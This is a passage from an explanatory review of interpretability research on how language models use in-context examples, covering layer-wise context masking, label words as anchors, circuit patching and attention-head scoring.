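The fixed plateau doesn't distinguish recognition from learning. It would favor recognition if a model needed more layers to learn from more examples. But an attention head combines information from all visible positions in one step, whether the prompt has one example or twenty, so a model could learn a new mapping from extra examples without using extra layers.

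The plateau has a practical use. If the upper layers don't need the examples, the model can skip processing them there. For a model with $n$ layers, a plateau at layer $r$ and $k$ examples, Sia and colleagues estimate the saving as

$$\frac{n-r}{n}\times\frac{k}{k+1}$$

The saving is the share of layers above the plateau multiplied by the share of the prompt taken up by examples, assuming the query is as long as one example. For Llama 3.1 with a plateau at layer 14 and five examples, the saving is 18/32 × 5/6, or about 47 percent. The paper rounds this to 50 percent in one place and 45 in another.

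With a plateau at layer 16, which the paper also gives for translation into French, the saving falls to about 42 percent. More examples would raise the saving, but never above 56 percent, the share of layers above layer 14. The formula is a rough count of processing and leaves out the text the model generates. The saving would also be smaller for a prompt used many times, because the hidden states of the examples don't depend on the query, so a system can compute them once and store them.

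### Changing one layer at a time

The researchers looked for the same layers in two other ways. In one, they switched off attention in one layer at a time. Llama 2's translations got worse when the layer was between about 15 and 18, where its masking curve also rose most steeply. GPT-Neo's translations suffered most around layers 10 to 15. In both models, switching off a single later layer did little harm.

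This agrees with the masking result for Llama 2 but fits GPT-Neo less well. GPT-Neo scored close to normal when attention was removed from any single layer from 15 on, but masking the examples reduced its performance until about layer 25. Removing attention from one layer still lets neighboring layers attend to the examples, whereas context masking blocks all the later layers together. Removing a layer's attention also stops it from attending to the source sentence, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the layer was collecting information about the task.

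Sia and colleagues also tested whether a few specialized heads did the translating. They trained an on-off switch for every head in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, with a penalty for leaving heads on, and could turn off only about 10 percent of them. Earlier researchers had removed up to 90 percent of the heads in translation-only models without much loss. Most heads in the upper layers of a general language model are therefore still useful, even though they no longer need to attend to the examples.

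The other experiment tested which layer is best to train so that a model translates without being asked. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a layer's weights while the rest of the network stays fixed. They trained one layer of Llama 3.1 at a time on 400 or 800 pairs of sentences, then gave the model a sentence with no instruction or examples. Without this training, the model continues in the source language and scores near zero. Since 800 pairs are far too few to teach a model French, any large improvement must come from the model using an ability it already has.

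Training helped most in the early and middle layers and much less in later ones. The benefit peaked before the layers where the masking curve rises. With only 400 pairs, training a single layer never got the model to produce French, and translation into English worked mainly when that layer was one of layers 10 to 15.

These results suggest that the later layers can act on a signal to translate only if it is present by the middle of the network. Being early isn't enough, since the lowest layers did not do best with 400 pairs. The match with the plateau is loose, because Sia and colleagues describe layers 10 to 15 as lying just before the recognition layers but put the plateau for translation into English at about layer 13, inside that range.

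### How hidden states cluster by task

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, approached the same question without blocking anything. (The version accepted for the ICLR 2026 conference has the title *From Compression to Expression*.) They took the hidden state of the last token in each prompt and measured, layer by layer, how tightly the states from the same task clustered together compared with the distance between tasks. For two tasks *t* and *t′*, the measure is

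$$\frac{\text{var}_t+\text{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert\bar h_t-\bar h_{t'}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average hidden state for task *t*, and $\text{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of that task's states from $\bar h_t$. If two averages are 4 units apart and both variances are 4, the value is 8/32, or 0.25. If both variances grow to 16, the value is 1 and the clusters are hard to separate. The researchers sum this value over all pairs of tasks.

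One group of tasks involved single letters: copying a letter, capitalizing it, or giving the next letter, the previous letter or the letter two places ahead. Another group involved lists, with tasks such as naming the first item. Each task had 100 prompts, usually with 15 demonstrations. Only the demonstrations differed between tasks, so the model couldn't identify the task from the query alone. The main model was DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and the same pattern appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

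The measure fell from the first layer to the middle of the network, as the prompts for each task became more alike, then rose again toward the last layer. The researchers call the fall compression. As the measure rose, applying the model's output step to the hidden states gave the right answer increasingly often. Inserting a task vector worked best at the layer where the measure was lowest.

Jiang and colleagues then used attention weights and gradients to estimate which connections between tokens mattered most to the answer. In layers 1 to 14, the strongest connections were within the demonstrations, from inputs to labels. In layers 15 and 16, they ran toward the final token, and from layer 17 on they mainly linked the query to the final token. This shift happens at about the depth where Llama 3.1 no longer needs the examples to translate into French. The agreement is suggestive, but the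 two studies used different tasks and different main models, and Jiang and colleagues didn't use context masking. Their clustering measure is also correlational, since hidden states can separate by task before or after the later layers have enough information to do the task.

The letter tasks can show that a model uses the pairing of inputs with outputs, which translation can't. A model could recognize English-to-French translation just from seeing English inputs and French outputs, even with the pairs shuffled. "Next letter" and "previous letter" can share the same inputs and outputs, so only the pairing tells them apart. When their clusters separate, the model has used the pairs to choose between tasks it probably knew already. This is recognition in the Bayesian sense from the previous section, but not under Pan and colleagues' equation.

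The experiments with wrong demonstrations point to the same conclusion. Accuracy held up when as many as 40 percent of the pairs were wrong. When all of them were wrong and the labels had no relation to the inputs, the fall and rise across layers disappeared.

More demonstrations tightened the clusters at every layer, and the states moved steadily away from where they would be without examples. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of one attention layer, in which *K* demonstrations give an average hidden state of

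$$\frac{1}{K+1}\,(\text{state with no examples})+\frac{K}{K+1}\,(\text{state with unlimited examples})$$

With five demonstrations, a sixth of the average still comes from the state with no examples, and with 15 only a sixteenth does. The whole change happens within one layer. Real models have many layers and use softmax, but the formula illustrates how extra examples could make the task clearer without moving the plateau that Sia and colleagues found. The demonstrations have to differ from one another for this to work. Repeating the same ones hardly changed accuracy or clustering.

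In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) report a similar division by depth in classification. They find that the hidden states of queries with different labels become separable in early layers and only later line up with the outputs the model has to produce. However, they measure separation between the classes within a task, rather than between tasks as Jiang and colleagues do.

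### Tasks with two steps

The closest replication on other models suggests that the idea of a single recognition point is too simple for some tasks. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied context masking to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and then capitalizing it. The demonstrations showed only inputs and final answers, so "fast" would appear with "Slow" but not with the intermediate answer, "slow".

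When the mask began early enough, the models often gave the answer to only one step, such as "slow". As the mask began at later layers, complete answers became more common until they outnumbered the partial ones. Yang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models pick up the first rule in earlier layers and the second in later ones. They saw similar shifts across the 15 tasks, using five demonstrations per prompt and 500 prompts per task. They also found a comparable order when they masked the parts of more realistic instructions.

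For a task like this, the plateau marks the layer by which the model has extracted the last information it needs from the examples. A mask placed somewhat earlier can leave it with only part of the task. The same may be true of translation, where a model could identify the task as translation before it identifies the target language. BLEU would not show this, because a translation into the wrong language scores about as low as no translation.

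The order of the steps is less certain than the crossing itself. A word like "slow" is usually lowercase, so the examples have to overcome the model's tendency to write it that way. The information about capital letters might arrive along with the rule about opposites but become strong enough to change the output only later.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the full translation experiment on newer ones. The nearest result from 2026 is in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, which tested Llama 3.3 70B on a classification task where adding examples lowered accuracy from 58.3 to 55.9 percent. Blocking the final token from attending to the examples in every layer raised accuracy to 59.3 percent.

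In such a case there is no recognition point, since the model never benefited from the examples. The experiment blocked only the final token's access to the demonstrations, so information from them could still reach that token through the other words of the query. The researchers had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each and caution that this might have contributed to the harm.

### What if the model doesn't already know the task?

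Sia and colleagues scored how well the models performed, which depends on both recognizing the task and being able to do it. They acknowledge that a model could recognize translation and still translate badly. Llama 2 was poor at writing code, and its HumanEval score rose gradually as the mask moved up, without the jump it showed in translation. It may have recognized the task over many layers, or it may have recognized it at one layer but written code too poorly for a jump to show. Checking only whether the output was a program, or whether a translation was in French, would come closer to measuring recognition.

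StarCoder2 raised the opposite difficulty because it was trained mainly on code, and the instruction and problem alone were enough for it to write Python. When the prompt included the instruction, it did well even with the examples hidden from an early layer onward. The plateaus at layers 19 and 20 to 23 come from prompts without the instruction.

The larger limitation is that the study covered only tasks that a model is unlikely to learn from the prompt. Sia and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for other tasks, which is plausible for tasks the model already knows, since the examples only have to indicate which one to do. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the model also has to get the answer from the prompt.

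Work on copying suggests that the model stops needing the examples at a later layer. According to *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), two groups of layers in the second half of Qwen3-8B are necessary and sufficient for retrieving an entity, such as a name, from the context. The first half helps only indirectly. Masking attention to the context from the middle layer onwards would therefore prevent the retrieval.

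Gao and Gao found something similar for invented labels. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, heads in layers 21 to 29 read from the demonstrations which label to give. Masking the examples from layer 18 on, halfway through the network, would leave those heads nothing to read. The plateau for a new mapping should therefore come well after the middle, even though Llama 3.1 can translate without examples from about halfway. Context masking could test this directly if it were applied to familiar and invented labels for the same sentences in the same model, but no published study seems to have done so.

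## What do the label words in the examples carry?

A short film review and its label take up a dozen or more tokens, and the final colon of the prompt can attend to all of them. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the model relies mostly on one token in each demonstration, the label word. Under this hypothesis, the model gathers information from the demonstrations into the label words in the shallow layers, then moves it from there to the final position in the deep layers to choose an answer. The paper calls label words anchors because of this role.

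The hypothesis fits how attention works. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the words of a review can't hold any information about the label that follows them. The label word is the first position in a demonstration where the model can combine the input with its output. It is less obvious what the model stores there. The hidden state of "negative" might record only that "negative" is a permitted answer, which narrows the choices. It might record that the task is to judge sentiment, so that the model can apply what it learned in pretraining. To learn a new mapping, the model would also need a record of what kind of review received this label.

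### Tracing information with saliency scores

Wang and colleagues first estimated which connections between tokens mattered for the answer. For each layer *l* they computed a saliency score,

$$I_l=\Big|\sum_h A_{h,l}\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial A_{h,l}}\Big|$$

$A_{h,l}$ is the table of attention weights for head *h*, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss, which is low when the correct label gets a high probability. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The derivative measures how much the loss would change if an attention weight changed slightly, so multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of the effect of removing that connection. A weight of 0.3 with a derivative of −2 contributes 0.6 to the score. A connection with a large weight contributes nothing if changing the weight doesn't affect the loss.

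The researchers averaged the score over three groups of connections: from earlier text to the label words, from the label words to the final position, and all others. Their main model was GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They gave it one demonstration per class and used four classification datasets: film reviews (SST-2), types of question (TREC), news topics (AGNews) and emotions in dialogue (EmoC).

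In the shallow layers, the flow from text to label words was strong and the flow from label words to the final position was weak. The flow from label words to the final position dominated in the deep layers. Both flows usually exceeded the average for all other connections.

Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. In the last layer, only attention from the final position can affect the answer, because no later layer uses the hidden states at other positions. The flow into label words must therefore drop to zero by that layer, and the average for "all others" includes many connections that can't affect the answer. The result for the shallow layers is more informative, since any position there could influence the answer.

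### Blocking, compressing and re-weighting the labels

To test the first half of the hypothesis causally, Wang and colleagues prevented the label words from attending to any earlier token in five layers at a time. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Blocking attention in the first five layers often changed the model's answer. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking it for randomly chosen non-label words.

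The weak effect of late blocking is unsurprising, because a label word that gathers information in the last five layers has few layers left to pass it on. Comparing label words with other words in the same early layers gives better evidence that label words have a special role.

The researchers also checked whether blocking changed the five most probable next words. With one news article, the model still ranked "World" above the other three topics after blocking in the first five layers. But while "World" and "Technology" had headed its five most probable words before blocking, the five were now a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". In this case, blocking didn't change the model's choice among the labels, but it weakened the model's tendency to answer with a label.

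To test the second half of the hypothesis, the researchers used AUC-ROC to measure how well attention to the label words predicted the model's answer. For the label "positive", this score is the probability that the final position attended more to that word on an input the model answered "positive" than on one it didn't, so 0.5 is chance. The score approached 0.8 in the deep layers of both models. This is a correlation with the model's own answers, right or wrong, and a model that favors one label word could also produce it.

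A compression experiment provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues saved the hidden states of the label words and the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", at every layer of a normal run. They then gave the model a query with only these saved states in place of the demonstrations. Accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, was as follows:

| What the model could use | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
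|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.90% | 56.82% |
| States of label words and formatting | 45.04% | 55.59% |
| States of formatting and the best of 20 random sets of other words | 41.72% | 52.34% |
| States of formatting and randomly chosen other words | 39.96% | 31.51% |
| Only the text of the labels and formatting | 38.77% | 40.83% |

GPT-J lost only about 1 point with just the saved label and formatting states. It did almost 15 points worse with the same words as plain text, so the saved states must have contained useful information from the removed reviews, questions and articles. GPT2-XL lost nearly 7 points with only the saved states, which suggests that its label words held less of this information.

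The label states weren't enough without the formatting. In a preliminary experiment with only the label states, the model favored common words such as "the" over the labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that it couldn't determine what type of output to give. The formatting states may also have carried more than formatting, because the colon after "Sentiment" comes after the review and can gather information from it. The results therefore don't show that all the useful information is in the label words. Random words with the same formatting did worse, but for GPT-J the best random set came within about 3 points of the labels.

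Both models were also weak at these tasks. Random guessing would average about 29 percent over the four datasets, and GPT2-XL scored only 23 points above that even with full demonstrations. On EmoC, which has four classes, it scored 15.44 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues improved these scores by adjusting how much attention the labels received. They noted that the attention weights on two label words *i* and *C* are related by

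$$\log\frac{A(q,p_i)}{A(q,p_C)}=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot(\mathbf k_i-\mathbf k_C)}{\sqrt d}$$

Here **q** is the vector used to search the earlier tokens from the final position, **k** is the label word's key vector, which is matched against **q**, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The formula resembles logistic regression, a standard classification method, but lacks a constant term for each class. The researchers added one by multiplying each label's attention weight by a factor learned separately for every head and layer. They trained these factors on four extra examples per class.

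Average accuracy rose from 51.90 to 68.64 percent. On film reviews it rose from 61.28 to 90.07, and on EmoC from 15.44 to 41.64. When GPT2-XL received the extra examples as ordinary demonstrations instead, the average fell to 46.87 percent.

The improvement confirms that attention to label words can strongly influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what they carry. The learned factors don't depend on the query, so they could help just by correcting a bias toward one label. The key vectors may be better evidence. On TREC, GPT2-XL had the most trouble distinguishing questions that ask for a description from those that ask for an entity, and this pair also ranked as the most confusable based on distances between the labels' key vectors.

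The main experiments used natural labels such as "Positive", so they can't separate learning from recognition. Wang and colleagues also replaced the film-review labels with "A" and "B", but GPT2-XL and GPT-J did little better than guessing. They switched to LLaMA-33B, which reached 83.0 percent accuracy with eight demonstrations per class. Blocking attention into the label words again did more damage in the first five layers than in the last five, and deep-layer attention again predicted the answer. Since "A" has no fixed connection with praise, the model had to learn from the demonstrations what each label meant. The result suggests that label words matter for new labels as well as familiar ones, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

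### Does the model look for similar examples?

If label words store information about particular examples, the model could answer by finding examples that resemble the query and copying their labels. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) describes such a process in three steps. The model first summarizes each input in the hidden state of the token (usually a colon) just before its label. It then copies this summary into the label word. Finally, the colon after the query attends to label words whose summaries resemble its own and copies their labels.

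The researchers tested Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Falcon, with 7 and 40 billion, on six classification datasets. Prompts usually had four demonstrations. To find where the model summarized a text, they compared its hidden states with the output of a separate model built to represent the meaning of sentences, checking whether the same texts came out as similar in both. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the colon before the label gave the best match, which improved over roughly the first 28 of 80 layers. The label words matched poorly, contrary to the idea that they are where the model mainly represents the text.

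The label words nevertheless contained some of the summary of the text. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a text's class from the hidden state at the colon, then applied it to the hidden state at the label word. It worked even when they had given the text the wrong label. If a negative review was labeled "positive", for example, the classifier still identified the review as negative. A second classifier could identify the assigned label from the same hidden state.

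The class of the text was easier to read when the label was correct than when the label was wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest that this effect weakens the influence of misleading examples and helps explain why random labels often do little damage, but the evidence is only correlational.

The model also seems poor at retrieving the right examples. More than half the heads that attended to label words didn't preferentially attend to those with the correct label. According to Cho and colleagues, these unselective heads copy labels almost at random, which biases the answer toward whichever label is most common in the prompt. A simple classifier trained on 256 examples predicted the query's class from layer 34 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 84.27 percent accuracy, while the full model's answers were right only 66.19 percent of the time. Layer 34 apparently contained more information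 about the query's class than the model's answers reflected.

To test the three steps causally, Cho and colleagues cut the corresponding attention links in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 68.55 percent with four demonstrations and 50.65 with none:

| Links cut in all layers | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| From each demonstration's text to the colon before its label | 30.60 |
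| From the query's text to the final colon | 28.38 |
| From the colon before each label to the label word | 3.42 |
| From the label words to the final colon | 10.22 |

Cutting the same number of other links lowered the score by less than 2 points in each case. The results suggest that all these links matter, but they don't fit the proposed circuit very well. The model still scored about 58 percent when the final colon had no access to the label words, although the circuit implies it should then do no better than without demonstrations. Cutting the link between the colon and the label word lowered the score by only 3.42 points, and the drop should have been larger if the label word got its summary of the text from the colon.

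The first result in the table is also hard to interpret. Cutting the demonstrations' texts off from the colons was worse than removing the demonstrations, so it must have done more than withhold information. It may have produced abnormal hidden states that disrupted later layers. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that other routes operate in parallel with their circuit. For example, the final colon could get information directly from earlier colons, though cutting the links between colons lowered the score by only 1.56 points.

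### Does "Berlin" bring up "capital"?

*Unveiling In-Context Learning* tests whether a label word carries the task's name by applying the logit lens to the label's hidden state at each layer. The score is one divided by the best rank the task's name reaches in any layer, so first place gives 1 and fourth place gives 0.25.

In a prompt that paired France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, "capital" ranked first at layer 17 in the hidden state of "Berlin". When the researchers replaced the labels with "bar" and "foo", the measure for "capital" at "foo" fell to 0.

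This is a weak test of whether the label word carries the task. Berlin is a capital in any context, so the model might associate "Berlin" with "capital" even if the prompt illustrated some other task. A label such as "foo" has no such association, and its hidden state might encode the task in a form that the logit lens can't turn into a word.

Another example partly addresses the first objection. In a prompt about the colors of objects, changing the label for "lime" from "green" to "gold" made "color" less prominent in the label's hidden state. Gold is a color too, so the pairing with "lime" may have mattered. But gold is also a metal, which might explain some of the difference.

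*Unveiling In-Context Learning* also tested copying by including the query itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. It used eight models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon-40B. On tasks that the models recognized by this measure, a wrong label lowered accuracy. Smaller models tended to repeat the wrong label, while larger ones more often relied on knowledge from pretraining. On TREC and EmoContext, which the models did not recognize by this measure, they tended to copy the label of the similar example, right or wrong. When there was no similar example, they often gave the label of the first demonstration.

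TREC and EmoContext are half of the datasets Wang and colleagues used to test their hypothesis, so the averages for GPT2-XL may combine tasks the model recognized with tasks where it mostly copied labels. Attention to label words would predict the answer in both cases.

### Are the label words enough?

Blocking a connection can show that a model uses it, but not that the connection is enough on its own. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the connections that the anchor hypothesis requires are enough. They disrupted all the others and measured how well the model still performed.

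They mainly studied Gemma-2 2B, a model from 2024, on five tasks. The model had to copy a word, capitalize it, put a verb into the past tense, name a country's capital, or name an athlete's sport. In these prompts, a tab separates each input from its output, and a line break separates the demonstrations. For a prompt about capitals, the minimal circuit has three types of link:

- from each country to the capital paired with it
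- from each of those capitals to the final tab
- from the queried country to the final tab

Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit because the model processes each demonstration separately before combining them at the end.

To disrupt a link from one position to another, the researchers used activation patching. Each attention head computes a key for a token, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is the information the token passes on. The researchers ran a second prompt in which random words replaced every input and output, and saved its keys and values. When the receiving position attended to the sending position, they substituted the saved keys and values in every head and layer. Other positions still received the original information.

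This method has an advantage over setting attention to zero because the random-word prompt keeps the tabs and line breaks. The model still receives a list of pairs and loses only the information about what the words were.

The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations. The third column is for the parallel circuit plus the links between demonstrations that the researchers selected for each task.

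| Task | 2B, full model | 2B, parallel | 2B, selected circuit | 9B, parallel | 27B, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | 84% | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Capitalization | 99% | 55% | 97% | 16% | 34% |

In the 2B model, the parallel circuit kept at least 85 percent of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 percent on capitals and capitalization. This partly supports the anchor hypothesis, since information that passes separately through each label word is enough for copying and most verbs, but not for every task.

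The missing information moved between demonstrations. For the capitals task, the researchers added links from each country to the next and from each capital to the next. For the capitalization task, they linked each output to all later outputs. The copying task needed no extra links. The selected circuits recovered at least 90 percent of the full model's accuracy on every task.

Bakalova and colleagues chose these circuits by their accuracy on the 2B model, so their success there isn't surprising. Their results in the 9B and 27B models are more convincing, because the same circuits also recovered at least 90 percent of full accuracy there. The parallel circuit did much better on capitals in these larger models but still failed severely on capitalization. With all their links intact, the larger models scored about 90 percent on capitals. Each test used 100 queries, so small differences between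 circuits mean little.

The previous blocking experiment couldn't have revealed this, because Wang and colleagues stopped label words from attending to anything before them, including earlier examples. The damage could have come from cutting a label off from its own input, from the earlier examples, or from both.

### What the links transport

Bakalova and colleagues then changed one kind of information at a time. When they replaced what the final tab read from the outputs with information from other correct pairs, such as other countries with their capitals, the model still answered correctly. When they used mismatched pairs instead, such as France with London and Canada with Beijing, the model failed. It therefore needed the relation between country and capital, not just the information that the inputs were countries and the outputs were cities.

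The same happened with copying, capitalization and verbs. The exception was the athlete task, where the model kept more than 90 percent of its accuracy with mismatched pairs, as long as the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. This result is the clearest internal counterpart to recognition as Pan and colleagues define it. The model identifies the task from the two sets of words, regardless of which athlete is paired with which sport.

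On the other four tasks, the label positions carried information that depended on inputs being paired with the correct labels, even though the model almost certainly knew the tasks already. As with the letter tasks that Jiang and colleagues tested, this counts as recognition in the Bayesian sense but not under Pan and colleagues' equation.

The links between demonstrations mostly carried information about types. Links from one country to the next carried the information that the inputs were countries, and links between outputs carried the type of output and sometimes the relation. Without this information, the model resorted to copying more often. With three demonstrations of capitalization, disrupting the links between outputs lowered accuracy from 89 to 56 percent, but only to 81 percent if the substituted outputs were also capitalized words.

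Bakalova and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to predict the outputs of linear functions. Shallow networks restricted to parallel links did much worse than unrestricted ones, and adding links between outputs closed most or all of the gap. So combining information across examples can also help with a new numerical rule, though these networks were far simpler than a language model.

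### When an example fits two tasks

The links between demonstrations became more important when individual examples were misleading. For example, some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", are the same in the present and past tense, so a demonstration that pairs "put" with "put" fits both the past-tense task and copying.

Bakalova and colleagues built prompts with seven verbs of this kind and three ordinary ones. The full 2B model still gave the past tense 95 percent of the time. The parallel circuit did so only 56 percent of the time, down from 93 percent on ordinary prompts, mostly because it copied the query. Adding links between neighboring inputs and between neighboring outputs raised this to 68 percent, and adding a larger set of links raised it to about 90 percent.

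Under Bayes' rule, the ambiguous verbs shouldn't cause this problem. "Put" with "put" fits both tasks, but "give" with "gave" rules out copying, so one ordinary verb should be enough to identify the task. The parallel circuit behaves more as if it tallies the demonstrations separately and counts the seven ambiguous ones as evidence for copying.

The researchers considered two ways that links between examples might help. Information from the ordinary examples could indicate to the model, at the ambiguous ones, that the task is past tense, or information from the ambiguous examples could strengthen the signal from the ordinary ones. To test these, the researchers replaced what the final tab received from one group of outputs with states from prompts that contained only one kind of verb. The intact circuit scored 90 percent in this experiment.

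| Outputs replaced | States from a prompt with only ambiguous verbs | States from a prompt with only ordinary verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the seven ambiguous verbs | 90% | 94% |
| Those of the three ordinary verbs | 2% | 46% |

Replacing the states of the ambiguous verbs made little difference, so the model didn't depend on them to identify the task. It depended on the ordinary verbs, but their hidden states had to reflect the presence of the ambiguous examples, and states from an unambiguous prompt weren't enough. The label state of "gave" in a mixed prompt therefore contains something it wouldn't contain if every other verb were ordinary too, which means an anchor can hold more than a summary of its own demonstration.

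### Does the information pass through the separators?

In Cho and colleagues' account, the model summarizes each text at the colon before its label, while Bakalova and colleagues find that the necessary information can usually reach the label word directly from the input. When Bakalova and colleagues disrupted all the links involving separators except the final tab, Gemma-2 2B lost at most 8 points on any of the five tasks with ten demonstrations. The larger models lost less.

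Bakalova and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment's result may have another explanation. Zeroing attention to the colon removes any information about the input stored there, but it also removes the information that a colon is present and a label should come next. Their own corrupted prompts keep the separators, so the model can still recognize the format. They conclude that, in their setup, the separators needn't carry information about the input.

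They also caution that this doesn't refute Cho and colleagues, who used longer texts and the word "Label" before the colon. A model may not need to summarize a single word such as "France" before it reaches "Paris", but it might need to summarize a sentence that mixes praise and complaint. Disrupting the separators in the ambiguous verb examples lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent, which is some evidence that whether a model summarizes depends on the input.

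In Cho and colleagues' own results, cutting the link from the colon to the label lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score by only 3.42 points. This small drop would be easy to explain if the label word could also get information directly from the text. Settling the dispute would require applying the patching method to longer classification prompts.

### The task or the pairing?

The two studies also disagree about retrieval. If the model retrieves examples similar to the query, how much the final position attends to each label word should depend on what is stored there. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing the label words' keys with keys from other correct examples of the same task. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. With ten demonstrations of capitals, for example, it went from 80 to 81 percent. Replacing the vectors that the final position matches against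 the keys made no clear difference either.

This probably reflects a difference between the tasks. If the query is "Germany", the answer "Berlin" isn't in the demonstrations, so the model can't copy it. Any correct pair can indicate the relation, and the model then recalls the answer from what it learned in training. In classification, the answer is one of the labels already in the prompt, and attending to a similar example could help the model find it.

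Gao and Gao tested the second situation with invented labels in newer models, again separating keys from values. In Qwen3-4B, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the demonstrations. Patching only the values at the label words in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 percent of the swap's effect on the answer. When they instead changed one sentence to the opposite class and kept its label, the keys at the label words in the same layers accounted for about 82 percent of the effect. The value thus identifies the label and the key records the class of the sentence before it, so together they store the pairing.

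The class information also reached the label words later than the original hypothesis might suggest. In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, the keys and values at the label words carried almost none of it in the first seven layers and nearly all of it in the next fourteen. The early layers that Wang and colleagues tested may supply something else that the label words need, or the order may differ between models.

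Some rules fall between these cases because no single example defines them. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B strings of letters labeled "1" if they had more than five letters and "0" otherwise. They saved the hidden states of the labels and inserted them into a prompt with different strings and random answers. Accuracy reached 66 percent, compared with 78 percent for normal demonstrations and 50 percent for guessing. On three similar rules, one tested with both 8 and 16 demonstrations, the inserted states recovered about 40 to 70 percent of the normal advantage over guessing, so the label words evidently carried much of the rule but not all of it.

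Zheng and colleagues removed the directions in which the label states varied with string length. Accuracy fell sharply only when they did this in early layers. It hardly changed in the middle layers, where inserting the states worked best, so the states there didn't simply carry the length of each string. The researchers conclude that the model had by then converted each example into something more abstract, which could be as simple as "long" or "short" together with a label.

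Anchors can therefore carry both the task and the pairing, and which one the model uses depends on what the answer requires. For capitals and verbs, the final position reads a relation the model has already learned, and the particular words that illustrated it need not matter. For invented labels, it has to read which class goes with which name. Familiar labels such as "positive" make both methods possible. When Gao and Gao used labels that named the classes, the heads that read the label words accounted for the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations, while the influence of the words' ordinary meanings came from elsewhere in the network.

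## Are there separate attention heads for recognizing and for learning?

To answer "positive" to the film-review prompt, a model must score both label words above the rest of the vocabulary and "positive" above "negative". Yang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that largely different attention heads produce these two results, which they call task recognition and task learning. They scored every head in six language models on both.

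### Two scores for each head

Direct logit attribution, which measures a head's direct effect on a word's score, would be the simplest way to find such heads. Lieberum and colleagues used it in 2023 on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. Yang and colleagues object that a head can raise the scores of the right and wrong labels equally, so a high value doesn't show that the head helps choose the right one. They expected accuracy to fall to the level of guessing among the labels when they removed the "learning" heads this method picked out, but it didn't. Most of those heads raised the scores of all the labels together.

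Their own method starts from the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors, which contains every vector one can build by scaling and adding them. If *a* is a head's output at the final position, the recognition score is the length of the part of *a* that lies in this space:

$$\text{recognition}(a)=\lVert \text{Proj}_Y\,a\rVert$$

The learning score compares the right label *y*\* with each wrong label *y′*. It averages how far the head raises the right one above the wrong ones, then divides by the recognition score:

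$$\text{learning}(a)=\frac{\text{average over } y' \text{ of } a\cdot(w_{y^*}-w_{y'})}{\lVert \text{Proj}_Y\,a\rVert}$$

Here *w* is a label's unembedding vector. Suppose that vectors have only three entries, that "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "negative" (0, 1, 0), and that "positive" is correct. Five possible outputs then score as follows:

| Head's output | Added to "positive" | Added to "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
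|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (0.6, −0.6, 1) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| (2.5, 1.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.92 | 0.34 |
| (0.006, −0.006, 1) | 0.006 | −0.006 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| (−2, −2, 0) | −2 | −2 | 2.83 | 0 |

The first output has a recognition score of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83, and a learning score of zero because it raises both labels equally. The second has a recognition score of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85. It puts "positive" 1.2 ahead of "negative", so its learning score is 1.2/0.85, or 1.41. The third entry of each vector affects neither score. It stands for anything in the output that doesn't directly affect the two label words, though later layers may still use it.

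The other three rows show weaknesses of the method. The learning score depends only on the output's direction, so an output a hundred times smaller gets the same 1.41. The output (2.5, 1.5, 0) widens the gap between the labels more than 80 times as much as (0.006, −0.006, 1) does, but has a quarter of the learning score of the latter. A head that strongly raises both labels and also favors the right one will therefore rank high for recognition and low for learning, so the small overlap Yang and colleagues found between their two lists of heads is partly a product of the scoring.

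The recognition score has a different flaw. It is a length, so it can't be negative, and a head that pushes both labels down scores as high as one that pushes them up.

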